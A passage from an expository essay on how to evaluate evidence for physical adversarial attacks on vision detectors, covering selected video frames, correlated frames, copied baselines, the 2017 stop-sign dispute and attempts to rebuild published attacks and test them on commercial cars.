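A defense is harder to copy than an attack pattern because it can't be reproduced from a paper's figures. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that finds the pixels of an adversarial patch and paints over them. Xu, Xiao and colleagues could not compare it directly with SAC, a similar defense that appeared at almost the same time, because SAC's code was unavailable and its evaluation used different datasets and attack conditions.

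Xu, Xiao and colleagues also had no implementation of two defenses for video classifiers, 3-BN and OUDefend, because the authors shared by both had not provided one. They therefore compared the published numbers. The classifier was right on 63.8% of attacked videos with 3-BN, 42% with OUDefend and 81.68% with PatchZero, although in PatchZero's test the patch was larger (5% of the picture instead of 1.2%), the attacker had 20 rounds of computation instead of 5, and the attack also targeted the defense itself.

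Outperforming another method under harder conditions is better evidence than doing so under unknown conditions, but the comparison still assumes that the classifiers and videos were about equally difficult. Xu, Xiao and colleagues tested on a random sample of 202 videos, and the only other method they could run on video themselves was ordinary video compression, a weak baseline. A common benchmark would remove the need for this assumption, and *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes one.

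### Whether a copied baseline is fair

The designers of an older attack could reasonably object that a screenshot is not their pattern, most obviously because it has lost resolution. Niederhut's own results suggest that this loss can be serious. His pattern scored 89% on the original video frames, 79% after he halved their width and height, and 7% after he reduced them to a quarter. He suspects that something similar happened to the copied patterns when the authors or publishers shrank the figures for the PDF. A loss of 80 points would reduce any of the published rates to zero. The test is an imperfect match, though, because shrinking a frame also blurs the person, whereas a blurred print on a shirt does not.

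Color is harder to judge. Hu, Chu and colleagues printed 729 colors on cloth, photographed them and fitted a formula that predicts how each will look on camera. A published pattern may already contain such corrections for one team's printer and fabric, and another printer will shift the colors differently. Neither Niederhut nor Cheng and colleagues measured how much this shift weakens an attack.

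Someone copying a pattern often has to guess its scale as well. When Niederhut printed one of his own patches at 25 by 19 cm instead of 35 by 25 cm, its success rate fell from 43% to 22%. But his copy of the T-shirt pattern covered 760 square centimeters, closer to the larger patch (875) than to the smaller (475), so size alone is unlikely to explain the copy's success rate of zero.

Finally, a different fabric stretches and wrinkles differently. In *DAP*'s digital tests, simulated creases reduced the success rate of a rival patch from 90% to 31%, but reduced that of DAP's own patch by only 9 percentage points.

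Niederhut replies to these objections that a successful patch should work despite such differences. He has a good case on fabric, and largely on scale too. People who wear these shirts will move, stand at different distances and buy different sizes, and a pattern that works on only one shirt is not much of a threat. The reply is less convincing for resolution and color. An attacker who designed the pattern has the original file and can adjust it to the printer, so the damage done by a screenshot matters only to someone who copies the design from a paper. Niederhut's zeros are decent evidence that such a person would fail with these three patterns, but they are weak evidence about the original shirts.

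Nearly all of these losses put the older attack at a disadvantage. The new attack is printed from its original file at its intended size, and is often tested on images similar to its training images. A copied pattern's score is therefore best treated as a minimum for the original, and beating it is weak evidence of progress. Researchers could measure the loss by printing a screenshot of their own pattern from their PDF and filming it next to a shirt made from the original file. Niederhut had everything needed for this test, as did Cheng and colleagues, but neither paper reports one.

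## What selected video frames can and cannot show

Papers on physical attacks usually print a few frames in which the detector has drawn a box around everyone except the person in the adversarial shirt. Frames that the authors selected support the claim that the attack can work, but not that it works in a stated share of frames or for as long as the camera can see the target. To check a success rate, a reader needs the full recording or a sample drawn from it without looking at the results. To check whether the attack lasts, the reader needs the frames in order, from the moment the target comes into view until it leaves.

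### How a weak attack yields good pictures

Suppose a team films a shirt for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, and the shirt hides its wearer in 10% of the 300 frames. That is a poor result, but it still gives the team 30 successful frames, far more than a paper has room to print. A figure showing six of them could look exactly the same as one for a shirt that worked in 90% of the frames.

Six frames drawn at random would be much better evidence. If the attack worked in only 10% of the 300 frames, the chance of drawing six successes in a row would be less than one in a million. When a random sample of x independent frames contains only successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate starts at

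$$0.025^{1/x}$$

and ends at 100%. For six frames it starts at 54%. The same six pictures can therefore rule out any rate below about one half or rule out almost nothing, depending on how the team picked them.

Researchers can select frames in good faith, since a figure is meant to show what a successful attack looks like. They can also select footage by deciding when to start and stop the camera. If a sign fools a detector from 30 m down to 10 m but not closer, a recording that starts at 30 m and ends at 10 m gives a success rate of 100%, while one that continues to the sign at a steady speed gives 67%. Filming ten takes of a demonstration video and posting only the best one creates the same problem.

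### Why a thousand frames may count as fifty

A team that counts every frame gets the right success rate for its own recordings. Readers usually want to know how the attack would do in a new recording, and the number of frames is a poor measure of how well the rate predicts that. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show the same person in almost the same pose and light, so if the attack works in one, it will probably work in the other.

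Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let n be the number of frames in all videos together, k the number of frames per video, and r the correlation between the results of two frames from the same video. The frames then carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With r at 0, every frame counts in full. With r at 1, the attack either works throughout a video or fails throughout it, and each video counts once.

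If 24 videos have 50 frames each and the correlation r between frames from the same video is 0.5, the 1,200 frames provide about as much information as 47 independent frames. Taking ten times as many frames from the same videos would raise that number only to 48, whereas filming 24 more videos would double it.

The T-shirt test by Xu and colleagues was close to this case, with 928 frames from 24 videos and a success rate of 57%. The margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way if the frames were independent, 7 if r were 0.1, and 14 if r were 0.5. The shirt's lead over the older patch, which scored 18%, is larger than any of these margins. The drop from 63% in the draft to 57% in the published version could easily be due to chance if r is anywhere near 0.5.

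Nobody outside the team can calculate r for this test. A list of the result for each frame of each video would be enough to do so, even without the footage. But that list would still leave out some of the dependence, because the 24 videos come from four places, and videos from the same hallway share its lighting and background.

### Hiding for a whole encounter

A success rate also doesn't show when the failures happen. A security camera that raises an alarm at the first sighting only has to detect the wearer once, and a single detection of a traffic sign is similarly enough for some cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this on four recent car models. They parked the car, showed it a stop sign or a speed limit sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place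 where it had stood.

Three of the four car models still had the stop sign in memory after a minute. One kept it on the display until the car had passed the spot. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization because the car drops the sign when it passes a place, not after a set time. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

To hide a sign from a car that remembers the signs it detects, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are m independent moments and the attack works at each with probability p, it works for the whole approach with probability p^m. An attack that works 90% of the time at each of ten moments therefore has a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. An attack that makes the car see a nonexistent sign needs to work only once, so even a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance of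 success over ten moments. Someone who compared only the rates per moment would wrongly conclude that the hiding attack is the greater danger.

The multiplication assumes that the moments are independent, which neighboring frames usually are not. Suppose a car makes ten drives past a sign, with ten moments in each, and an attack must work at every moment of a drive to succeed. If it works at 90 of the 100 moments, it succeeds in nine drives when all ten failures fall in the same drive, but in none when each drive has one failure. A published rate of 90% per frame fits both outcomes, so readers need the sequence of results to tell which occurred.

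Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to three published attacks on stop signs, RP2, SIB and FTE, which they had rebuilt themselves. They divided the last 30 m before the sign into 5 m stretches and measured how often each attack hid the sign in each stretch. From these rates they estimated the chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach as

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

where n is the number of stretches, fᵢ is the success rate in stretch i, and d is the distance from which the detector can find an unaltered sign. The speed of the car is v, and t is the shortest time it needs to memorize a sign. The exponent is the number of memorizing moments that fit into one stretch.

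| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average per frame | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

All three attacks look effective by the usual measure, with success rates of roughly 50% to 90%, but two of them drop to 6.6% or less over a whole approach. RP2's average is misleading because the attack hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 m, where a photographer could take many convincing pictures, but fails in nine out of ten frames between 5 and 10 m.

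The exact figures for a whole approach are less certain than they look. Since the experiments showed only that one second is long enough to memorize a sign, Wang and colleagues averaged over values of t from 0.05 seconds to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. SIB's figure depends heavily on t. At 30 mph, with d at 30 m, the formula gives 70% if the car needs a full second, 50% if it needs half a second, and 17% if it needs a fifth of a second. The formula also treats the moments as independent, so SIB might do better if its failures are concentrated in a few drives.

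The conclusion about the other two attacks is more certain. Even when t is a full second, the formula gives RP2 15% and FTE 7%, because each has a stretch of road where it nearly always fails. But the calculation uses ordinary research detectors and adds the memory afterwards, so its estimates may not match how any car on the market behaves.

Memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. One version of SIB hides signs, and a second makes a detector report a sign where there is none. The second version worked only about a third as often per frame, but it succeeded more often over a whole approach, 87.6% to 45.1%. In another case, a refinement to a sign-faking attack would have seemed well worth the effort to a designer who looked only at frames, because it raised the per-frame rate from under 70% to over 80%. The rate for a whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

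### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

A dispute over altered stop signs is the best-documented case of outsiders testing a claim on the original team's footage. In 2017 Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues published *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. They covered one stop sign with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign, and put stickers on another. Classifiers misclassified the altered signs in photographs from many angles and distances and in video from a moving car. The team cropped each image to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, and posted its videos on the project's website.

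Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that a car's images do not come already cropped to the sign. A car needs a detector to find the sign first, and the detector seldom places its box exactly. A pattern that fools a detector must therefore work at many sizes and positions within the box, whereas a tight crop removes most of this variation. The detector also uses more detail. The researchers estimated that each prediction in the YOLO detector draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, and it can also use the sign's surroundings.

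They tested the objection on the other team's material. YOLO and Faster R-CNN found every altered sign in the pictures printed in the paper. In the posted videos, both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The other team then supplied full-resolution versions of the videos on request. YOLO did better on these than on the posted versions, and Faster R-CNN found even small and distant signs.

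The printed pictures were enough to show that the signs did not reliably fool a detector. Evtimov and colleagues had presumably chosen them as good examples of the attack, so selection biased against the attack cannot explain the failures. In this respect, selected frames are much better evidence against an attack than for it.

Unlike the pictures, the videos showed how detection changed as the camera approached and allowed a comparison with a real sign. In the posted versions, YOLO stopped detecting signs once they became small in the frame. Someone with only those versions could have blamed the attack for misses caused by low resolution. The full-resolution files helped to separate the two effects.

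Lu and colleagues' work also had a weakness, since they reported no detection rates. They considered the effects too strong to need significance tests, so "about as well" is their judgment. But they posted the videos with the detectors' boxes drawn in, so doubtful readers could check for themselves. They also limited their conclusion to the evidence of the time, writing that detectors might not be immune but that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled one.

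That was true for about two months. In December 2017 both sides published signs that did. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed three patterns, printed them, stuck them on a real stop sign and drove past with a camera. They also counted how often Faster R-CNN missed a normal sign nearby, which gives a control for each pattern:

| Pattern | Frames in which the detector missed the altered sign | Frames in which it missed the normal sign |
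|---|---|---|
| First | 64 of 185 (35%) | 78 of 187 (42%) |
| Second | 115 of 201 (57%) | 82 of 159 (52%) |
| Third, much more heavily altered | 131 of 209 (63%) | 54 of 205 (26%) |

Any of the three signs could have supplied dozens of pictures of an apparently successful attack, but only the third did clearly better than no attack. The control is imperfect because the normal sign was 20 inches wide and the altered ones were 30, and a smaller sign is easier to miss from far away. The second pattern may therefore be somewhat more effective than the table suggests, but a raw success rate of 57% would still have greatly overstated its effect.

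Even the third pattern worked poorly at close range. Against a background of sky, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in only 17 of 81 frames taken from far and medium distances, but in 48 of 51 taken nearby. A car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly have recorded this one before passing it.

The original group replied with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which introduced two rectangular stickers that hid a real stop sign from YOLO v2. The group again posted its video. The note gives no success rates, but it reports that YOLO detected the sign in the video once the camera came close, a detail that still frames could easily have left out. Eykholt and colleagues argued that a car would by then be too near to brake safely, and readers could judge the distance themselves from the video.

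The rates followed in a longer paper, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. The group designed both a poster and a pair of stickers against YOLO v2, and then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to see whether the attacks carried over. The table gives the frames in which each detector missed the sign:

| Attack | Place | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
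|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Poster | Outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers | Indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Stickers | Outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

These results show that a printed pattern can fool a standard detector, which settles the narrow question Lu and colleagues had raised. They are weaker evidence of how often it would do so on a road. Each percentage seems to come from a single approach that lasted several seconds. The 236 frames give a precise rate for that approach, but the rate could have been quite different on another approach in different light. The paper has no figures for an unaltered sign. Faster R-CNN also discarded any detection with a confidence below 80%, which made it easier to fool.

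Each recording began 30 feet from the sign and ended when the sign had left the picture. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in 0.7 seconds and cannot stop within it, so the test leaves out the part of the approach in which a driver or a car would have to react. If the group filmed at the usual 30 frames a second, the camera covered the same 30 feet in seven or eight seconds, which is a walking pace.

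The full recordings would also clear up why the number of frames differs between the two detectors. The group ran the same videos through both, but the counts differ in all four rows, for instance 230 and 249 for the stickers outdoors. The reason may be harmless, such as a different way of extracting frames, but the paper doesn't give one.

Eykholt and colleagues reported that the stickers did worst when part of the sign was out of the picture, presumably because part of the pattern was missing too. The poster, which covers the whole sign, did not have this problem. Eykholt and colleagues did not think a few detections would undo the attack, since a real system would generally act on the majority of its predictions. Wang and colleagues' later tests on cars suggest otherwise, at least for the three models with a memory. The RP2 in their table is a rebuilt version of the same attack, and it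 also failed close to the sign.

The disagreement about majorities is about how cars work, and the answer may differ from car to car. Readers with the full sequence of detections can check whether the attack would have succeeded under a rule based on a majority, a single sighting or a second of continuous sightings, which they cannot do with only the stills or the figure of 63.5%.

### Twenty examples from the T-shirt team

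Authors sometimes share part of their material with other researchers, which is more useful than a printed figure but can have the same selection problem. *We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) tested a defense on images of the adversarial T-shirt that Xu and colleagues had provided. The defense starts with a small block of the image and gradually enlarges it, running the detector each time. In an ordinary picture, a person detected in a small region should still be detected in a larger one. If the person disappears as the region grows to include more of the pattern, the defense reports an attack.

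For the T-shirt test, the team drew ten images at random from an indoor scene and ten from an outdoor scene, and the defense caught all 20. It had caught 95 of 100 of the team's own examples, which were made with other patches. The T-shirt test was valuable because the images were borrowed and the designers had not adjusted anything to suit the shirt. A defense often does well on attacks that its designers made themselves.

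The defense caught all 20 images. If they were a random, independent sample of all frames in which the shirt had worked, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the defense catches would start at about 83%. Liang, Li and Huang drew the 20 at random from the images they received, so the sample is representative of those images. It may not be representative of everything that the T-shirt team filmed, because the paper does not say how the team chose the images it sent.

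A team that sends examples to a colleague would naturally choose clear ones, with the wearer close to the camera and plainly undetected. The defense might do worse when the wearer is far away or the person's score is only just below the threshold. The images could also be near-duplicates. If each scene's ten images came from a single video and r was 0.5, the 20 would carry the information of fewer than four independent images. Even four successes out of four would put the lower end of the interval at only 40%.

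The test also did not measure false alarms on the T-shirt team's footage, because it used no frames of people in ordinary clothes from the same scenes. The defense raised no false alarms on 100 ordinary pictures its designers collected, which is reassuring, but those pictures did not come from the elevator or street where the shirt appeared. The full recordings would have allowed a test on every frame, including those where the shirt failed, with the results grouped by video.

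### How recent clothing papers choose their frames

When a team withholds its footage but states how it sampled the frames, readers can at least judge what the success rate refers to. Recent papers vary considerably in how much detail they give about sampling.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, use one of the clearest rules for selecting frames, taking one per second. Their clothes are meant to hide the wearer from detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a heat camera. They filmed 116 videos, which produced 5,220 pairs of images, and used ordinary clothes and a random pattern as controls. The average success rate in these physical tests was 71.0%. If r, the correlation between frames from the same video, is 0.5, their images carry as much information as about 227 independent ones,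 nearly five times as many as in the T-shirt test. The gain comes from the number of videos, and taking only one frame per second loses little because the frames in between are nearly copies.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed two actors turning in circles and extracted frames at even intervals. They do not state how many frames they used, but every percentage in their main table of physical results is a multiple of 1/128, so the number was probably 128, or 64 per actor. These frames cover the viewing angles well but represent the range of people poorly, and more frames of the same two actors would not fix that.

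Sampling a full turn evenly also gives every angle the same weight, so the resulting average doesn't suit every question. Zhang and colleagues broke down their results by angle, which shows differences that a single average would hide. They found success rates above 80% from the front against every defense they tested, and generally lower rates from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern. A person walking straight toward a camera would therefore evade detection more often than the average over all angles suggests, while someone turning around in front of it might be detected when in profile.

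*AdvTiles* (2026) also reports its results by angle. Its clothing had a success rate above 90% at most angles, while ordinary camouflage, filmed as a control, had almost no effect. The remaining angles matter for anyone who wants to stay hidden while moving, because a camera is most likely to find the wearer at those angles.

*UV-Attack* reports how many frames were tested but not how they were chosen. In a test across six settings, including a classroom, a home and the outdoors at three times of day, it reports success rates of 92% to 98% on 100 frames extracted from each video. A one-minute video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames. One hundred taken at regular intervals would represent it well, but one hundred chosen by eye could show almost any success rate above zero. Elsewhere the paper reports a physical success rate of 82% against the detector that the clothing targets. Different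 scenes and poses could explain the gap, as could the choice of frames.

Sampling frames at regular intervals helps measure the success rate per frame, but it can miss a short failure. At one frame per second, a detector could find the wearer for half a second without any sampled frame showing it. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by scoring whole videos of people walking. One measure is the share of frames in which the attack works, calculated for each video and then averaged. Another is the share of videos in which the detector never finds the wearer. A third averages the detector's highest confidence scores in each video, to show how exposed the wearer is at the worst moments.

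These measures can differ widely for the same clothes. If an outfit hides its wearer in 95 frames of every 100-frame video, the average per frame is 95%, but the share of videos without any detection is 0%. The stricter measure is also far more sensitive to editing. Cutting the five frames with detections from each video would raise both measures to 100%. Readers can rely on the stricter measure only if they know that the recordings are complete.

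## Rebuilding an attack without the original data

A team without the original footage can still rebuild the attack and film its own test. Some researchers consider this better science than checking old files. They argue that the original data need not be released, because a general claim should hold on new data and a competent group can rebuild the method from the paper.

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, argued that in machine learning as a whole, a repeat experiment is more powerful the more it differs from the original. (He uses the two terms in his title the other way round from the National Academies, so the "replicability" he dismisses means rerunning the original materials.) His example is the speed of light. In 1671 the astronomer Rømer noticed that the timing of eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io depended on where the Earth was in its orbit, and he inferred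 that light takes time to travel. Many contemporaries preferred explanations based on the motion of Jupiter and its moons. Most scientists accepted Rømer's inference only after 1729, when Bradley reached the same conclusion from small shifts in the apparent positions of stars. Sharing everyone's code and data, Drummond thinks, would take a great deal of work and do little except expose fraud.

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, make a narrower argument about code. If a team releases none, others have to write their own from the description, and the method spreads only if that works. They do not oppose sharing code, but they think it can hide an incomplete description. Their example is word2vec, a program that turns words into lists of numbers. Researchers used the released code for six years before anyone publicly documented that it did not follow the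 steps in the word2vec paper.

### What new data can test

The argument works well for broad claims. Teams have made detectors miss people and signs with so many patterns, printers and cameras that nobody needs the first team's videos to believe it can happen. But a success rate, unlike the speed of light, depends on what is tested and where. If an attack succeeds 63.5% of the time with one pattern, one detector and one stretch of road, another team could correctly measure 30% somewhere else without contradicting that result.

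Drummond's rule is therefore misleading when a rebuilt attack fails, though it is sound for successes. An attack that still works on a different street, with a different camera and printer, is probably robust. If it fails, any of those differences could be the reason, and the more differences there are, the less we can infer from the failure about the original result. New data also can't reveal a mistake in the original count.

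### How often rebuilding succeeds

A competent group can sometimes work from the paper alone. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which Edward Raff tried to re-implement the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without the original code. He succeeded with 63.5%, and the share rose to 84% after he contacted the original authors.

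Gundersen and colleagues had less success with 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending up to 40 hours on each. They reproduced at least part of the results for 6 of the 7 papers that came with code and data, but for only 5 of the 15 that came with data alone. The sample is small, and a gap this large would occur about 6% of the time even if code made no difference. The count of six is also generous, because one success is based on only one of the paper's ten experiments.

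They did not attempt the remaining eight papers, because these required new data or special hardware. A physical attack without released footage would have been in this group, so the success rates above are little evidence of how often someone could rebuild one.

### Three rebuilt attacks on stop signs

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to rebuild physical attacks, working on RP2, SIB and FTE. None of the three original teams had released its method. Wang and colleagues followed the papers closely and also consulted all three teams. They then tested each rebuilt attack on the same detector and at the same distances as in the original paper.

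They also measured transfer, meaning how well an attack computed against one model works on others. The rebuilt attacks' transfer rates are averages over six research models.

| Attack | Success rate in the paper | Rebuilt | Transfer rate in the paper | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% | 35.7% |

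The rebuilt RP2 and FTE attacks had success rates very close to the published ones, which supports the view that a competent group can rebuild an attack. SIB's success rate was 24 points higher than the original. Wang and colleagues suspect that this gap comes from differences in the settings and in the real-world images used to make the patterns robust. They consider an exact copy "fundamentally impossible" without the original materials.

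A close match is also weaker evidence than it seems. The original 63.5% for RP2 comes from 230 frames of what appears to be a single approach to the sign. Even if those frames were independent, the margin of error would be plus or minus 6 points, so agreement within 3 points is partly luck. A match in one test does not guarantee a match in another. The rebuilt FTE scored 98.7% in the original set-up but averaged 47.5% over the last 30 m before the sign.

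*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, shows the same problem with RP2. The rebuilt attack reached 61.0% in the original set-up, which covers the last 30 feet (9 m). The team then filmed the sign from the road, as a passing car would see it, instead of moving straight toward it. From there, the attack failed in most frames at less than 10 m. To find out whether the original stickers would have done as badly, someone would have to print the original pattern and film it from the same position.

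The roadside test also included an unaltered sign, which YOLO v2 never detected beyond 20 m. RP2's near-perfect rates at those distances, which reappear to the decimal in the later study, therefore reflect the detector's limits, not the attack's strength. Averaged over nine distances from 4 to 45 m, the detector missed the RP2 sign 71.2% of the time and the unaltered sign 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the RP2 sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

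For SIB, the 2023 team did not have to rebuild the pattern, because the original authors shared the images they had printed for their own physical tests. The signs worked in 53.1% of cases against YOLO v3 but in only 5.2% against Faster R-CNN, where the attack had some success at 40 to 45 m and none at closer range. Wang and colleagues suspect that their copy of Faster R-CNN, from a public toolbox, differed from the one the original team attacked. They could have checked this by running the original trained detector on their new videos, but they had only the pattern images, so the failure remained unexplained.

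### Four commercial cars

In the later study, Wang and colleagues also tested the rebuilt attacks on the four car models whose memory for signs they examined. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs, and one recognized both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The team computed each of the three attacks against two research models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, making 30 combinations.

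They drove each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking garage, on sunny afternoons, and checked the brightness with a light meter. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run.

The attack failed all three times in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded all three times in the other two. Those two used the stop sign and the same car, one with RP2 and one with SIB. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the transfer rates in the three original papers average 51.6%.

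These two figures measure different things. The cars either displayed the sign or did not, after a whole approach, whereas researchers usually calculate transfer rates from single frames. Three runs are also few. If an attack fails in all n independent runs, the 95% upper limit for its true success rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 63% for three runs. Wang and colleagues reply that a car has several chances to detect the sign on each approach, so a few more runs would probably not have changed the outcome. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed completely in that time.

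Even so, a drop from 51.6% to 6.67% is too large for counting alone to explain. Weaker copies of the attacks could explain part of it. The rebuilt FTE reached only 35.7% on the six research models, compared with 89.8% in the original paper, so most of its decline appeared before it was tested on any car. But the rebuilt RP2 transferred more than twice as well as the original, so poor copying cannot explain the whole drop. The six models also differed from those in the original papers, so even this comparison cannot separate the effect of the pattern from that of the target.

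The cars could be harder to fool than the research models. Three of the four keep detected signs in memory, and when Wang and colleagues adjusted the research-model results for such a memory, the average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. But the one vulnerable car was easier to fool than most research models, and the team could not inspect any of the cars' internal systems to find out why.

The original rates might also have depended on the distances, light and choice of frames in the original footage. The FTE paper reported a success against a commercial car but did not name the model, and none of the ten FTE combinations worked on the four cars that Wang and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues likewise list five car models but, as agreed with the manufacturers, do not say which four they tested. Anyone repeating their two successes would first have to identify the car.

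With the missing materials, researchers could distinguish these explanations with little effort. If the six research models missed the sign in about 90% of frames in the original FTE videos, the rebuilt pattern would explain the difference; if they missed it in only about 36%, the choice of models would. Driving the same cars past a poster printed from the original file would then show whether the original attack fools them.

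### A rebuild with public code and data

In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied GRAPHITE, an attack on a traffic-sign classifier. They had much of the material that Wang and colleagues lacked, because GRAPHITE's designers had released their code and the classifier's training images come from a public collection of German signs.

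GRAPHITE starts with a patch that covers the whole sign and adjusts it until it works on at least 80% of a set of transformed pictures, such as ones with a changed viewpoint or brightness. It then cuts away the areas that contribute least and adjusts the smaller patch again. When a patch no longer works, GRAPHITE returns the last one that did. The published measure, robustness, is the share of transformed pictures on which the patch works.

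Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version and compared it with the published result:

| Version | Transformations | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Original set | 77.53% |
| Rebuilt | Original set | 75.37% |
| Rebuilt | None | 68.44% |
| Rebuilt | Different set | 54.97% |

The paper alone would not have been enough to rebuild the attack. Some settings, such as the step size and the number of iterations, appeared only in the released code, and the code needed repairs. Hamon and Junklewitz say the work took considerable time.

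Hamon and Junklewitz's version came within about 2 points of the published result under the original conditions, so the drop to 54.97% is due mainly to the new transformations and little of it to poor copying. Wang and colleagues could not draw such a conclusion about the cars. Hamon and Junklewitz suspect that the attack is overfitted to its standard set of transformations, though the results also varied a lot with the sign and the false label chosen.

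Further digital tests support the same conclusion. In one series, robustness fell from 70% to 35% in brighter pictures, to 23% after a change of perspective, and to between 7% and 18% when the team combined several changes.

Next they printed patches on ordinary office paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack tolerated changes in lighting fairly well, but a small change in the camera's angle and direction was enough to make it fail. They did not find a stable way to make robust physical patches in the time they had. They give no success rate for this part, so it is better evidence of how difficult the work is than of how often the attack fails.

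Releasing the files was therefore not enough, even for two specialists who had already reproduced the digital result. The public files covered the computation, but the difficulties started with printing, placing and photographing the patch. Hamon and Junklewitz note that papers tend to neglect these steps.

Physical experiments can be easier to repeat in other fields. The *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2026) for Swarical, a system that locates tiny flying lights, reports that a second team repeated four of five camera experiments with only small variations. The team had public code and the authors' advice, but had to use a different camera. Those experiments relied on printed markers designed to be easy for cameras to read. An adversarial pattern lacks that margin for error because it exploits a particular model's weaknesses.

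### Printers, placement and cameras

With the original files, a second team could skip only the first of the four steps that Wei and colleagues distinguish, which is computing the pattern. The team would still have to manufacture the pattern and film it, and both steps change what the detector receives.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colors, scanned it, and found that the printed colors were on average about 46% less saturated than the requested ones. *DOEPatch* (2023) reports that printing a patch on a cotton T-shirt also changed its texture, making it less smooth than the digital file.

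The effect of such changes depends on the pattern. In a simulation from *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), random color errors of up to 20% reduced one patch's success rate from 89.4% to 83.3% and a darker patch's from 74.2% to 27.3%. Two teams with equally poor printers but testing different patches could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether published attacks hold up.

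An attack's results also vary with the patch's placement and surroundings. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) reports tests that moved a patch designed for the hood of a toy car to the trunk and the door, and also changed its shape. It concludes that a patch should be used under the conditions for which it was trained. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), printed patches lowered the detector's scores by 25% to 85%, depending on the car and its environment.

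A camera never records exactly the same picture twice. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared a phone, a stereo camera and a dash camera, and found differences even between consecutive pictures of one scene from the same device. A strong attack should survive these differences, but one that barely works may succeed in one picture and fail in the next.

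An attack's designers sometimes cannot explain why it failed, even with all the original files. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), a team attached printed patches to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches had worked digitally, but none of the printed versions worked, regardless of size, resolution or paper. The team suspected scale and lighting but could not rule out a mistake of its own.

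Good records help with some of these problems. Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on model cars and photographed them inside a printed frame meant to show the camera's position. They later found they had assembled the frame incorrectly. They could still calculate the camera's distance because the photographs recorded the focal length and they knew how long each model car was. A reader with only the final success rate could not have noticed or corrected the mistake.

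None of those decals fooled the model. But the test was small, and the 95% upper limit for the true success rate was 13.3%, above the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted. By the formula above, a limit of 13.3% corresponds to 21 trials. An attack that works 12.1% of the time would fail in all 21 about 7% of the time, so the result does not refute the simulation. Three more failures would have brought the limit just below the predicted rate.

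### What a failed replication proves

A failed replication counts against the original claim only to the extent that it would have succeeded if the claim were true. Let p be the probability that a reader gave the claim beforehand, b the chance that a replication fails even though the claim is true, and c the chance that it fails if the claim is false. After a failure, the probability that the claim is true is

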